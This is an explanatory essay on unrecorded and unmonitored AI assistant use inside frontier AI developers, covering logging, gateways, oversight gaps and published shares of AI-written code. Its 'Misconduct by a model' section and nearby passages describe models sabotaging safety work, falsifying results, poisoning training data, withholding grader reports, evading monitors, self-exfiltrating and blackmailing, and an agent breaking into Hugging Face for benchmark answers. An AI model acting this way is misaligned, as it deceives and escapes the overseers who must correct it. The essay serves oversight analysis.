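# Unmonitored use of AI assistants by researchers inside AI developers

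## What unmonitored use means inside an AI developer

Inside an AI developer, use of AI is unmonitored when neither people nor software check it for signs of trouble. The companies in question are the frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their researchers now do much of their daily work through AI assistants, which answer questions and draft text or code in conversation, and through coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run code over many steps with little human input.

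A session with such a tool can leave a transcript, which records the prompts, the outputs and the actions taken. Logging means keeping transcripts or other records of use, whether or not anyone reads them. Monitoring means examining the use, by software, people or both. People often confuse the two, which makes a company that keeps full records but never examines them sound careful.

Unmonitored use matters because researchers use these assistants to improve AI systems. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that undetected errors or sabotage in AI research and development could carry over into successor models. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight this work needs and the oversight it gets. Assessing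 whether unrecorded use widens that gap first requires defining what a record of AI use would consist of.

### One research task, from idea to write-up

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments (including code and data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. Writing up comes after that. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher wants to know whether removing a certain kind of document from a model's training data makes the model less prone to flattering its users.

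She begins by asking an assistant for rival explanations of the flattery and advice on which to test first. The advice may be worth having, since Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. A transcript remains if the chat tool keeps its history. Otherwise, the project's files start at the next step, with the idea already chosen, and nothing shows which alternatives she dropped on the assistant's advice.

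A coding agent then writes the document filter and the training script. Code merged into the company's shared codebase leaves the best record of any step, because the version history stores the change, its date, who submitted it and usually a reviewer's comments. But approaches that the agent tried and abandoned, or a test that it switched off along the way, appear only in the transcript. A script that the researcher runs once from her own folder and then deletes may leave no record at all.

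The code also determines what records a later run leaves, because programs write their own log lines as they run. These logs are separate from transcripts of conversations with the assistant. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) covers 4,550 proposed code changes from 81 open-source projects. In 58.4% of the projects, agents modified log statements less often than people did. Explicit instructions about logging appeared in only 4.7% of the changes, and agents failed to follow them 67% of the time. People made 72.5% of the later repairs to the logs. The figures come from open-source software projects, so they are only a hint about research code at an AI developer.

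The filter then needs example data, so a model labels several thousand documents and writes replacements for some of them. Chan and colleagues describe such machine-generated data as increasingly important to AI research. The dataset remains as a file, but the prompts that produced it are lost unless someone saved them, and a later reader may not be able to tell which lines a model wrote.

A training run leaves an entry in the job scheduler, the software that shares out a company's computers, showing who started the run, when, and on which machines. AI can help with the monitoring and repair that large runs need, though Chan and colleagues find little data on how well it does so. The AI's part in this work may not appear in the operating record at all. In a 2025 collection of accounts from its own teams, Anthropic described how its data infrastructure staff used Claude Code when a computing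 cluster stopped taking new work. They gave it screenshots of their dashboards, and it guided them menu by menu through Google Cloud's interface until they found a warning that the cluster had run out of network addresses. Because the staff did the clicking themselves, any log on the cloud side would show employees at work, and only the Claude Code transcript would show where the steps came from.

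Finally, the assistant draws plots, looks for patterns across runs and drafts an internal memo. The memo's edit history lists the researcher as the author of the pasted paragraphs. Most of the plots she looked at and threw away are gone.

The company ends up with a decent record of what the researcher did, but nearly everything about the AI's contribution is in transcripts, if it is recorded anywhere. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI systems' work may be easier to audit than the same work by a person, because the systems generate extensive logs and intermediate reasoning. That advantage depends on someone keeping this material.

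### Four conditions

Any one session is in one of four conditions:

1. Unrecorded: the company has no record of what happened in it.
2. Recorded but unexamined: a record exists, and nobody has looked at it, by hand or with software.
3. Examined by software only.
4. Examined by a person, often after software has flagged it.

In the strict sense, "unmonitored" use is use that is not recorded, or that is recorded but that neither people nor software have examined. Some people also apply the word to sessions that only software has examined, because they count only human review as monitoring. A statement such as "most internal use is unmonitored" can therefore easily be true in the loose sense but false in the strict one.

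After an incident, investigators can read a stored transcript for as long as the company keeps it. For an unrecorded session, they have to rely on traces such as code history, scheduler entries, and people's memories. Software can check every transcript, but it may miss kinds of trouble its builders did not foresee. A person may notice these problems but has time to read only a tiny share of the sessions.

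A developer could give several very different but honest answers when asked how much internal AI use it monitors. Suppose its researchers hold 1,000 sessions in a day. The company has records of 800, software examines 600 of those, and people read 6 of the 600. Coverage, the share of internal AI use that monitoring examines, is 60%. If the company counts only the sessions in its logs, it will get 75%, because the other 200 are missing from its total. The share that a person has read is 0.6%. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), developers do not currently disclose what fraction of internal agent activity they monitor.

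A company can count how often its engineers run AI agents without monitoring what the agents do. According to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, Google co-founder Sergey Brin required every engineer on Gemini, the company's main family of models, to use internal agents for complex tasks, and Google tracks the use of its coding tools. Usage counts of this kind can show that an engineer ran an agent, but not what the agent did.

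Code review is a more serious candidate. Google says that AI generates 75 percent of its new code and that human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. But reviewers read the finished code, and the session that produced it may be in any of the four conditions. In their list of questions for developers, Charnock and colleagues ask what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and ask separately about safety measures such as logging interactions.

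### Which models count as internally deployed

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that developed it, whether or not the public can also use it. Much of the literature defines it more narrowly. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and they limit their study to highly advanced systems with broad capabilities. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, keep the word "exclusively" and add that the system must already be in operation. The restriction makes sense for their purposes because they worry about systems that outsiders cannot see, and outsiders can at least test a model that is on public sale.

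Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as one that carries out "privileged tasks" inside the lab: AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, alignment and safety research, or maintaining core infrastructure. They reject restricting the term to models that outsiders can't use, arguing that outside access is unimportant for most concerns. They prefer to call those exclusive models "unreleased models", and they grant that these raise problems of their own, such as judging how much harm a thief could do with one.

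The choice of definition can greatly change a coverage figure. If a developer examines every session with its unreleased model and none with its public one, and 100 of its 1,000 daily research sessions use the unreleased model, its coverage is 100% under the exclusive definition and 10% under the definition by task. Once the company releases the new model, no sessions count under the exclusive definition, although the same researchers are doing the same work with the same permissions.

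Stix and colleagues could reply that they define an AI *system* as more than a model, including certain prompts and the databases that the model draws on. Claude Code connected to Anthropic's private codebase is then arguably a system that only Anthropic has, even though anyone can pay to use the underlying model. Kwon and Casper seem to reason this way, since one of their opening examples is Claude Code configured to reach a company's proprietary code. But this reasoning risks making every new configuration a new system, and Kwon and Casper themselves stress that internal systems change continuously.

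Counting by task is the broader definition, and it is more useful for studying how AI research gets done, because a flaw in a training set does the same damage whichever model produced it. It is also harder to apply. Someone has to know what the task was, and for an unrecorded session nobody may know, whereas the name of the model is much easier to establish.

### How use goes unrecorded

According to Kwon and Casper, outside customers reach a model through interfaces that meter and log their access. Employees sometimes have deeper access, which lets them rewrite the model's standing instructions or change which tools it connects to. A company may well log employee access as thoroughly as customer access, but it has to choose to. If it doesn't, nobody outside will notice, because internal use produces none of the user reports, independent analysis or press coverage that follow a public product.

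Most of the ordinary gaps in monitoring come from habits familiar to any programmer. A researcher runs a model or an agent on her own machine or on a borrowed part of the cluster, and the session history stays in a local file until she clears the disk. She writes a short script that sends a model several thousand questions and keeps only the average of the answers. She asks an assistant a question on her phone through a personal account, and her employer has no record of the session, though one may exist elsewhere. Or she copies an error message from one window into another and copies the answer back by hand. Both programs may keep good records, but nothing links the advice in one to the change in the other.

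None of this takes any wish to hide.

### What a gateway records, and what goes around it

The usual technical remedy is to route AI requests through one gateway, a program that receives each request from people's tools, records it and forwards it to the model. Coder's *Monitoring* documents one commercial gateway, although AI developers may well build their own that record different information.

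For each request it intercepts, Coder's gateway stores the latest user prompt, the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), the model's reasoning and every tool call the model makes, such as a command to run a program. It links these records to the employee's login. Administrators can search the records by person, model, provider or date and export them to the company's security systems. The gateway keeps the data for 60 days by default.

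These records are extensive but fall short of a full transcript, because they don't include the model's written answers or the results of tool calls. The gateway tries to identify the program behind each request from a label the program sends about itself. Some programs send no recognisable label, so one of the categories is "Unknown". Coder presents the records as a way to see usage patterns, track costs and judge how widely staff have adopted the tools. A company can keep all the records without examining any, so that its sessions go from unrecorded to recorded but unexamined. After 60 days, the company no longer has the records unless someone has changed the setting or exported the data.

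The larger limit is that a gateway intercepts only the traffic that people send through it. It misses a model on the researcher's own machine, a personal account on a phone, and any script that calls a model directly. A day of such work looks the same in the gateway's records as a day without AI. A company can narrow the gap by blocking other routes on its network, but that doesn't prevent use on the phone.

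### When the assistant belongs to a rival

Some of the AI that helps to build a company's models comes from a competitor. According to The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), a Bloomberg report from April, Google barred most employees from using outside tools such as Claude Code and Codex on security grounds, with exceptions for those who could show a business case. Three former employees said some teams at Google DeepMind used Claude Code anyway, including people working on Gemini. By September, Google had loosened the policy to let all its engineers use Claude through Antigravity, its own coding platform, within quotas and with Gemini still the main model, according to 商傳媒's *Google 開放工程師使用 Claude AI 模型整合趨勢挑戰內部自研* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by Business Insider.

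Such use can still be monitored, but the route a request takes affects who can record it. When an engineer's copy of Claude Code sends prompts directly to Anthropic's servers, Google has a copy only if it arranged for one. Requests made to Claude through Antigravity pass through a Google product first, so Google can log them. The September arrangement therefore probably improves oversight, even though it lets many more people use a rival's model.

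Like Google, Meta and Microsoft rely on Claude. They are two of Anthropic's biggest corporate customers, and both are working to cut their employees' use of Claude, according to The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude*. Much of that use may have nothing to do with AI research. Any use that does is hard to classify under the existing definitions. For example, Google's use of Claude to work on Gemini is not internal deployment in the usual sense, because Google did not develop Claude, though Charnock and colleagues' wording could stretch to cover it. A tally of Google's internal deployment would leave that work out, and at Anthropic it would appear as customer traffic.

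## The case that unrecorded use weakens oversight, and the objections

Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, makes the most direct argument for recording internal use in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (2025). The piece first appeared that April in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, as "AI companies should monitor their internal AI use".

He begins with the premise that companies use powerful unreleased models for important jobs, such as writing security-critical code and analysing the results of safety tests. This premise has good support. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report as a key finding that frontier AI companies use their own best models to build better ones, often before releasing them. Private conversations persuaded them that the practice was "real and widespread". Some of these conversations took place at a closed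 workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 for people from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society.

Adler then argues that an AI model can cause harm before it is released. A carmaker can drive a faulty prototype around its own campus without hurting pedestrians outside. A biology lab testing a new pathogen must monitor conditions such as air pressure, or the pathogen may leak. He thinks AI is more like the pathogen, since a model that helps write the security code meant to contain it could use that role to escape.

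His last premise is that nobody is watching internal use closely enough. After reviewing public materials, Adler worries that this use is "largely unmonitored", and he tells readers to assume that a company can't see all the ways its staff use its models unless the company says otherwise. At a minimum, he wants companies to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of trouble such as scheming (a model pursuing its own aims while hiding them), and follow up on what they find. He expects companies will soon also need control systems that can step in during a session.

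The claim that use is largely unmonitored is the weakest of the premises, because it rests on what companies hadn't said in public by April 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked developers that year which safeguards they require for broad internal deployment. In the July answers, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI ticked logging all internal inputs and outputs and keeping them for at least 30 days. Zhipu also ticked analysing all interactions for abnormal activity. OpenAI pointed to its policy of adding safeguards for models with "Critical" capabilities, and said it had no such model. In the answers published in November, from a group that now included Anthropic and Google DeepMind, only one company ticked logging and none ticked analysis. A company that ticked nothing may still keep logs, so the answers are consistent with Adler's worry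 but don't prove it. The answers are also getting old, and frontier companies now have AI models review transcripts of their internal agents after the fact, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. Such review is part of what Adler asked for.

Even if all the premises are true, they only support monitoring the dangerous work, whereas Adler asks for logs of everything. The missing premise is presumably that nobody can tell beforehand which sessions will be dangerous. A researcher may ask about a plotting library and a safety filter in the same session, and a model could deliberately weaken a security check while tidying an unrelated file. Storing the text also costs little compared with running the model. Analysing all of it costs more, so a company could reasonably start by analysing logs from agents that can change security code or training data.

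Reading logs afterwards works better for slow harms than for fast ones. If a model copies itself to an outside server at noon, an analyst who reads the transcript at midnight can learn how it happened but can't prevent it. The same analyst could still catch a flaw in a dataset that nobody will train on for months.

### Pathogens or test planes

One reader on the forum LessWrong agreed about the danger but thought test planes were a better comparison than pathogens. Engineers can test a plane's components indoors, but eventually they have to fly the whole plane, and then it can damage its surroundings. Adler replied that he had been thinking about casualties, and that an internal test flight hadn't seemed to him to reach that level. He had also wanted to convey that a company might breach containment in a way it couldn't repair.

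Whether AI is more like a test plane or a pathogen affects which records developers should keep. A test plane becomes dangerous to outsiders when it takes off, and engineers know when that will be, so they can concentrate their checks before the flight. A pathogen is dangerous for as long as it is in the building. Logging all use makes sense if AI resembles the pathogen but looks excessive if it resembles the plane.

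The reader's evidence supports Adler here. The reader pointed out that AI systems that improve code have already removed essential features from it, so they may well remove some security checks too, and this could happen on any working day. The comparison with biology is weaker in another respect, because a lab usually has a fair idea of what its pathogen does, whereas people still disagree about whether a model would try to escape at all.

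A more modest version of the comparison avoids this problem because it requires only that a model can do harm before anyone sells it, not that it behaves like a germ. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney (2025) want the AI industry to learn from the strict security of nuclear and biological research. They add in a shorter essay, *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), that labs handling dangerous pathogens are not exempt from oversight just because they don't sell a product. Stix and colleagues also draw lessons from the rules on biological agents.

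### How automation changes the oversight gap

Whether unrecorded use weakens oversight depends on how much oversight the work needs and how much it would otherwise get. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI-generated outputs for errors. Oversight demand is the amount the work needs, and oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, which takes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap depends on how much oversight people achieve, which may be well below capacity if a company decides to save money or is negligent.

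Suppose a team makes 100 changes a week that deserve a careful check. It has the capacity to check 80 but checks only 60, leaving a gap of 40 unchecked changes. Coding agents then raise the number of such changes to 300, and new monitoring software raises capacity to 250. The team now checks 150, two and a half times as many as before, but the gap has grown from 40 to 150.

No one can fill in these numbers for a real company. Chan and colleagues avoid setting an absolute level of demand, because people differ over how much speed or money they would give up for safety. They ask instead whether automation raises or lowers each quantity.

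Some effects narrow the gap. If AI makes fewer mistakes than people, the need for oversight falls. If it takes over routine coding, researchers have more time for checking, though they may spend that time making models more capable, which increases the need for oversight again. Software may also be able to read the AI's extensive logs better or more cheaply than people can. And a company can monitor an agent continuously, while Chan and colleagues consider doing so with people impractical and socially unacceptable.

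Other effects widen the gap in oversight. AI agents produce more experiments, code and decisions per day, and some of their results may be hard for people to follow. Agents may also make more errors than people, because they lack ability, because someone has poisoned their training data, or because they have learned to get a high score without doing the task. Researchers who only give instructions lose the detailed knowledge of the code that they need to spot mistakes, and companies may employ fewer researchers. If progress speeds up, each decision matters more and people have less time to make it.

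Only some of the benefits to oversight depend on records. Fewer mistakes and freed time help whether or not anyone keeps a transcript, but fuller logs, software that reads them and continuous monitoring all depend on one. A company whose researchers use AI off the record still has a larger volume of work and staff who know their own code less well, but it loses much of what was supposed to make up for those problems. This is a better reason to worry about unrecorded use than Adler's escape scenario, because it holds even if no model ever tries to escape.

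Toner and colleagues conclude that human oversight would probably decline as AI does more of the research. People could in principle follow the AI's contributions closely, but researchers already struggle to understand the outputs of current systems. Competition also pushes companies to automate quickly even if they dislike the effects.

Workshop participants disagreed about how far the decline would go. On one view, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, until people understand almost nothing of the process. On another, AI takes over coding and experiments but can't devise whole research programmes or operate data centres, so people stay closely involved and the pace stays manageable. Others imagined researchers continually finding new kinds of work that AI couldn't yet do. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain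 away the other's observations. All of this is expert opinion from a day-and-a-half workshop in mid-2025, and nobody measured oversight. Still, keeping logs is an easy precaution even if the slower view is right, and it matters much more if that view is wrong.

### Errors that nobody can trace

Many problems in research are honest errors, and when AI has done the work off the record, people may be unable to find out where an error came from. One workshop participant, a frontier company employee, described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. Suppose 20 of them contain a scoring rule that rewards the model for switching off a failing test, and months later the new model starts switching off tests in real work. With transcripts, the company can look for the instruction that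 led to the bad rule and withdraw every environment that came from it. Without them, someone has to inspect all thousand environments or discard them. Acharya and Delaney warn in AI Frontiers that biases an untrustworthy model passes to its successors could compound over time.

Human researchers have never kept full records. Nobody transcribes what they say at a whiteboard, and their notebooks leave out false starts, but science still works because other people can repeat the experiments. So sound research doesn't require a complete record, and the case for keeping every casual question to an assistant is weak if honest error is the only concern.

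But a colleague can usually question the person who did the work, and an engineer who chose a cut-off for a data filter will often remember why a month later. Toner and colleagues describe AI systems as unable to build up information over time as people do, so a researcher who asks a fresh session why an earlier one chose that cut-off is likely to get a plausible guess. If a product carries notes from one session to the next, those notes are a record. Missing notes also matter more as the volume of work grows, for example from two scripts a day written by a person to two hundred written by her agents.

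Another objection is that code review can catch errors without a record of AI use. A bug does the same damage whether a person or a model wrote it, and a competent reviewer who finds it doesn't need to know which did. This objection is strong for merged code, though how strong depends on how many AI-introduced errors reviewers miss. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how often that happens, and Stix and colleagues worry that there will be more AI-written code than people can review.

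Review also does not cover work that never becomes merged code, such as an assistant's misreading of a plot, or the thousand environments if they enter training as data.

### Misconduct by a model

A model might also do damage on purpose, or at least behave as though it intended to. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a two-day workshop with 20 participants, describes how this could happen once agents do most of a developer's research and engineering. The paper defines that point as when giving up agents in a lab's software research would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers.

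A misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could then sabotage safety work to hide those goals. It might slip dangerous knowledge or goals into the synthetic data that trains other models. It might falsify the results of a critical safety experiment, or put bugs into the code to slow the work down. Developers also use models to grade the behaviour of other models, and a grader could fail to report what it detects.

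Clymer and colleagues also describe "unauthorized internal deployment", in which agents use the company's computers for their own purposes. An agent with computing power for machine learning experiments might use it to study how to defeat the software that monitors it, or to copy itself to new machines. It might also compromise the servers, so that the developer no longer knows what is running on them. They compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that hid its code from Iranian scientists. Acharya and Delaney warn of similar risks, which they call "internal rogue deployment", "self-exfiltration" and "successor sabotage".

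The evidence for all this is thinner than the list suggests. In AI Frontiers, Acharya and Delaney cite a 2024 demonstration of "sleeper agent" models, which pass safety tests but misbehave under a particular condition, and a 2023 study in which as few as 100 poisoned training examples changed a model's output. They also cite Anthropic's tests of 16 leading models, all of which turned to deception and even blackmail when that helped them reach their goals. These experiments show that models can behave badly and that safety tests can miss it, but not how often this happens in ordinary research work. Real incidents are better evidence of that. Toner and colleagues call the risk of misaligned systems exploiting automated research "more speculative" than the ordinary loss of oversight.

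If the risk of sabotage is real, the objections that were strong when the concern was honest error become much weaker. Repeating an experiment corrects a mistake, but it may not correct a falsified result if the same model runs the repeat. The comparison with human research, which is also patchily recorded, doesn't help much either, because a thousand sessions with one model may share a hidden flaw in a way that a lab's employees don't. Code review is less reliable too, because a saboteur writes code to pass it. The reviewer sees a plausible change to a security check, while the transcript might show that nobody asked for it. If a model acting as a grader withholds what it saw another model do, there is no code to review.

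Developers have remedies other than keeping transcripts. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and suggest inspecting training data and overseeing experimental code to do so. They also recommend tools to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, but they don't ask developers to log every conversation. A company could do much of this detection by tracking how its computers' time is used, without reading any chats. This would be a good way to catch a secret training run, but it could easily miss a falsified safety result, which might take almost no computing power.

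Another objection is that AI is already easier to oversee than people are, because it leaves fuller records. This is a good answer to the claim that automation must make misconduct harder to detect, but it does not apply to sessions that nobody recorded.

Even where a company keeps records, they may be becoming less useful for oversight. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes an incident in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a widely used library of AI models and data, to get the answers to a benchmark test. One researcher who analysed the incident said that agents generate too much activity for people to monitor realistically without more AI. According to Axios, OpenAI's newer model Astra also writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, which OpenAI says was not intentional. A log of Astra's actions can still show that it deleted a file,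 but with less written reasoning, an investigator may find it harder to tell whether the deletion was a mistake or an attempt to hide something.

If a company uses more AI to read the logs, a monitor that shares the flaws of the model it checks could miss the behaviour it is meant to find. Clymer and colleagues advise developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. A company with complete logs therefore still needs either a monitor it has good grounds to trust or people with enough time to check the monitor's work.

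### Misuse by an insider

An employee can use AI to do things that the company would never allow. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, exploiting legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. It adds that the definition also covers AI systems if "person" is replaced with "entity". This broader definition is useful for borrowing security methods, but it obscures the fact that an employee can pick a route that leaves no record, while a model usually has to work through the tools and connections the company has given it, unless it manages to break out of them.

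Internal access can make an insider more dangerous than an ordinary customer. Stix and colleagues point out that safeguards on internal systems may be weaker than those on public products. Some researchers need "helpful-only" models, which their developers haven't trained to refuse harmful requests. In the Future of Life Institute's November survey, two companies said they restrict such models to staff who apply with a legitimate research need, and only for a limited time. An employee with such a model could ask it for help stealing the company's software or planting a hidden goal in its next model.

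Automation may also remove some of the researchers who would have objected to dangerous work. Chan and colleagues note that if far fewer researchers are involved, decisions about dangerous capabilities could fall to a handful of people with few checks on them. Someone who wanted to train a model in secret once needed colleagues, any of whom might have refused or reported it, but agents might do the work without objecting or telling anyone.

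Logging helps mainly where the company controls all access to the model. An unreleased model runs on the company's computers, so the company can require every request to pass through a recorded channel. Use of a public chatbot on an employee's phone isn't recorded, but the chatbot can't see the company's private code unless the employee copies it across. The fuller records that AI use leaves are valuable if an employee planning something harmful stays on the recorded channel, because he has to tell the assistant in plain words what he wants. Code review can catch some harmful additions to the shared codebase, but it doesn't stop him from taking material out of the company.

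Monitoring also burdens employees who intend no harm. INSA, an American association of intelligence and security professionals, warns that continuous monitoring of behaviour raises legitimate concerns about privacy and trust. It adds that automated systems can misread behaviour, and that a false alarm can create reputational or legal risks if the employer acts before a person has checked it. Adler says that companies should monitor internal use "even if they fully trust their employees", since his concern is the AI's behaviour. But monitoring the AI also means monitoring employees, because nobody can judge whether an agent was right to delete a file without seeing what the employee asked for.

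How much this matters depends on the tool. An agent that works for six hours on one instruction produces a record that is nearly all machine activity, and few people would object to software scanning it. But in a long chat with an assistant, perhaps half the text is the researcher thinking aloud. She may say she doesn't believe a colleague's safety result, or doesn't understand something she is supposed to know.

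Even if the privacy objection is right, the harms are just as likely. How much privacy employees lose depends on which harm the company is trying to prevent. To trace errors, a company can store transcripts and let nobody open them until something has gone wrong. To catch a misbehaving model, it can have software read everything and show people only what the software flags. Catching insiders is harder to do without intruding on employees, because they are the ones under suspicion.

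Companies also have commercial reasons to hesitate. In AI Frontiers, Acharya and Delaney concede that strict security could slow development and put off talented people who are used to Silicon Valley's open culture. They mean measures such as isolated networks, which are far more burdensome than a log. But researchers who dislike being watched can move their awkward questions to a personal account instead of resigning, and the company then has fewer records than before it started monitoring.

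## How much of their work developers say AI does

Developers say AI now writes most of their code, and Anthropic says AI has a substantial part in nearly all of its research. This makes unrecorded use more than a minor problem. None of the published figures measures how much AI use a company records or checks, but each company had to decide what to count, and those decisions give some idea of which work leaves a good record.

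### Shares of code

The best-documented figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about how much of the company's research and engineering AI has taken over. They report that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before the research preview of Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly put the share at 90% or more. Favaro and Clark explain in a footnote that the leaders' figure included scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80% covers only lines merged to production.

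Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, The Decoder reported. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) attributes that figure to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. For OpenAI's figure of 80%, it cites a video interview on X with the company's president, Greg Brockman, in which the relevant passage lasts twelve seconds.

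| Company | Date | AI's share | What counts as AI's | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80% | Lines the company can attribute to Claude | Lines merged to production |
| Anthropic's leaders | By May 2026 | 90% or more | Their estimate of what Claude wrote | All code, including scripts and experiments |
| Google | 2026 | 75% | Code that AI generated | New code |
| OpenAI | 2026 | About 80% | Code that AI wrote | OpenAI's code |

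Google has the lowest figure in the table, but the figures don't rank the companies reliably because they may count different things. Google says its engineers review the AI-generated code, which suggests that its figure covers code on its way into the shared codebase. Brockman's 80% could refer to merged code or to everything that people and agents at OpenAI produce. Switching from one measure to the other might raise a company's figure by ten points without any increase in its use of AI.

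Anthropic calls its 80% figure conservative. The software that attributes lines to Claude misses some, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include files that other programs generated automatically.

A second figure from the essay gives a rough idea of how much the gaps in attribution matter. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024, 97 of them written without Claude, would merge 800 now. If Claude wrote 80% of the 800, she wrote the other 160 without it, which is more than the 97 she wrote when Claude could barely help her. That is hard to believe, especially when one Anthropic employee says in the essay that they haven't written any code for about five months. If the engineer still writes 97 lines herself, Claude's share is about 88%. The calculation applies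 a company-wide percentage to a typical engineer, so it can't settle the true share, but it suggests that the gaps are not trivial.

These gaps are also evidence that the records are incomplete, since Anthropic can't always tell whether a model wrote a line of code, even after the line is merged. Bodkin and colleagues explain part of the difficulty. When a developer uses AI on her own machine, the company can track it only through voluntary reports, audits, close monitoring of the machine, or software that guesses whether a model wrote the text.

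### Eight times as much code

The essay gives two different baselines for the eightfold figure, first the years 2021 to 2025 and later 2024 alone. Output per engineer held steady until 2024 and climbed during 2025, so the two baselines can't be equal. If output in 2025 was double the earlier level, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. This difference is small compared with the increase itself.

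Favaro and Clark concede that counting lines measures quantity and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, has tried to work out what the figure implies for the speed of research. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. He argues in part that work other than coding can limit how much code people produce. If an engineer spends half her time on such work, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only let her finish twice as many projects and merge twice as much code.

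An eightfold rise therefore means that AI has sped up the other work too, that engineers now produce more code per project, or both. More code per project would be bad for oversight, because reviewers would have more to read for the same amount of progress. Anthropic already describes human code review as a new bottleneck.

### The dispute over 90%

People can easily misread a share of code, as the history of Anthropic's 90% figure shows. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In September, he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He later told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams". But articles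 reported that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which appeared a little over seven months after the prediction, disputes this. Redwood, an AI safety non-profit, concluded from public statements and private discussions with Anthropic employees that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and roughly 50% across the company. The share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if all code that was at all useful was counted, including scripts run only once.

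So Anthropic could have justified reporting either 50% or 90% at the time. Redwood's numbers are an outsider's estimates, but Anthropic later drew the same distinction between merged code and all code, which makes the explanation more credible. By May 2026 the two figures were much closer, at over 80% and at least 90%.

Even a precise figure for the share of code written by AI can be misleading, because AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would otherwise have written. An engineer who writes 100 lines by hand for an experiment might ask an agent for a 900-line web page to display the results. AI has then written 90% of her code, but she did the experiment the same way she would have without it. Redwood guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would probably be less than twice as productive. One reader thought that was far too low if the code was good enough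 to merge, and would have been surprised by anything under four times.

The percentages also depend on what counts as code. Redwood left out code that models write as practice during training, and anything better described as synthetic data, such as practice environments that AI generates in bulk. It would include environments that an employee might plausibly have built by hand. The thousand environments that a company employee described at the Georgetown workshop could fit either description. If they count as data, they could shape the next model's behaviour without appearing in any of these percentages.

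Redwood wanted Anthropic to publish a precise number in an official document and explain what the number included and how the company measured it. The essay's footnote provides much of this information. In its August 2026 Risk Report, a formal assessment of the dangers its models pose, Anthropic used the vaguer phrase "large majority" for Claude's share of merged code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

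### What merged code leaves out

For oversight, the most important difference between the two percentages is that one leaves out code that was never merged. In a hypothetical week, a team and its agents write 1,000 lines. They merge 300, of which AI wrote 240, and throw away the other 700, of which AI wrote 665. AI therefore wrote 80% of the merged code and 90.5% of all the code (905 of 1,000 lines). Both percentages are close to the ones Anthropic has given. But the merged record contains only 240 of AI's 905 lines, or 26.5%, so a reviewer could check every merged change and never see the other 665.

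Some of those lines may be important. If a throwaway script miscounts a model's refusals on a safety test, the memo reporting the result will be wrong, and nothing in the shared codebase will show why.

The company may still have the discarded 73.5% of the AI's code in transcripts, in the coding tool's logs or in a backup of the researcher's folder. If it keeps every transcript, it has all 905 lines. If 200 of the discarded lines came from unlogged sessions and no other copy exists, 22% of the AI's lines are unrecorded. The percentages that companies publish would be the same in either case.

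The share of Anthropic's code that gets merged is not public, but the company's two percentages would limit it if they were exact. If AI writes 80% of merged code and 90% of all code, merged code can make up at most half of the total, because even if AI wrote every unmerged line, raising the average from 80% to 90% would take one unmerged line for every merged line. At that limit, AI would have written 400 of the 500 merged lines and all 500 unmerged lines in every 1,000, so at least about 56% of the code it wrote would be unmerged.

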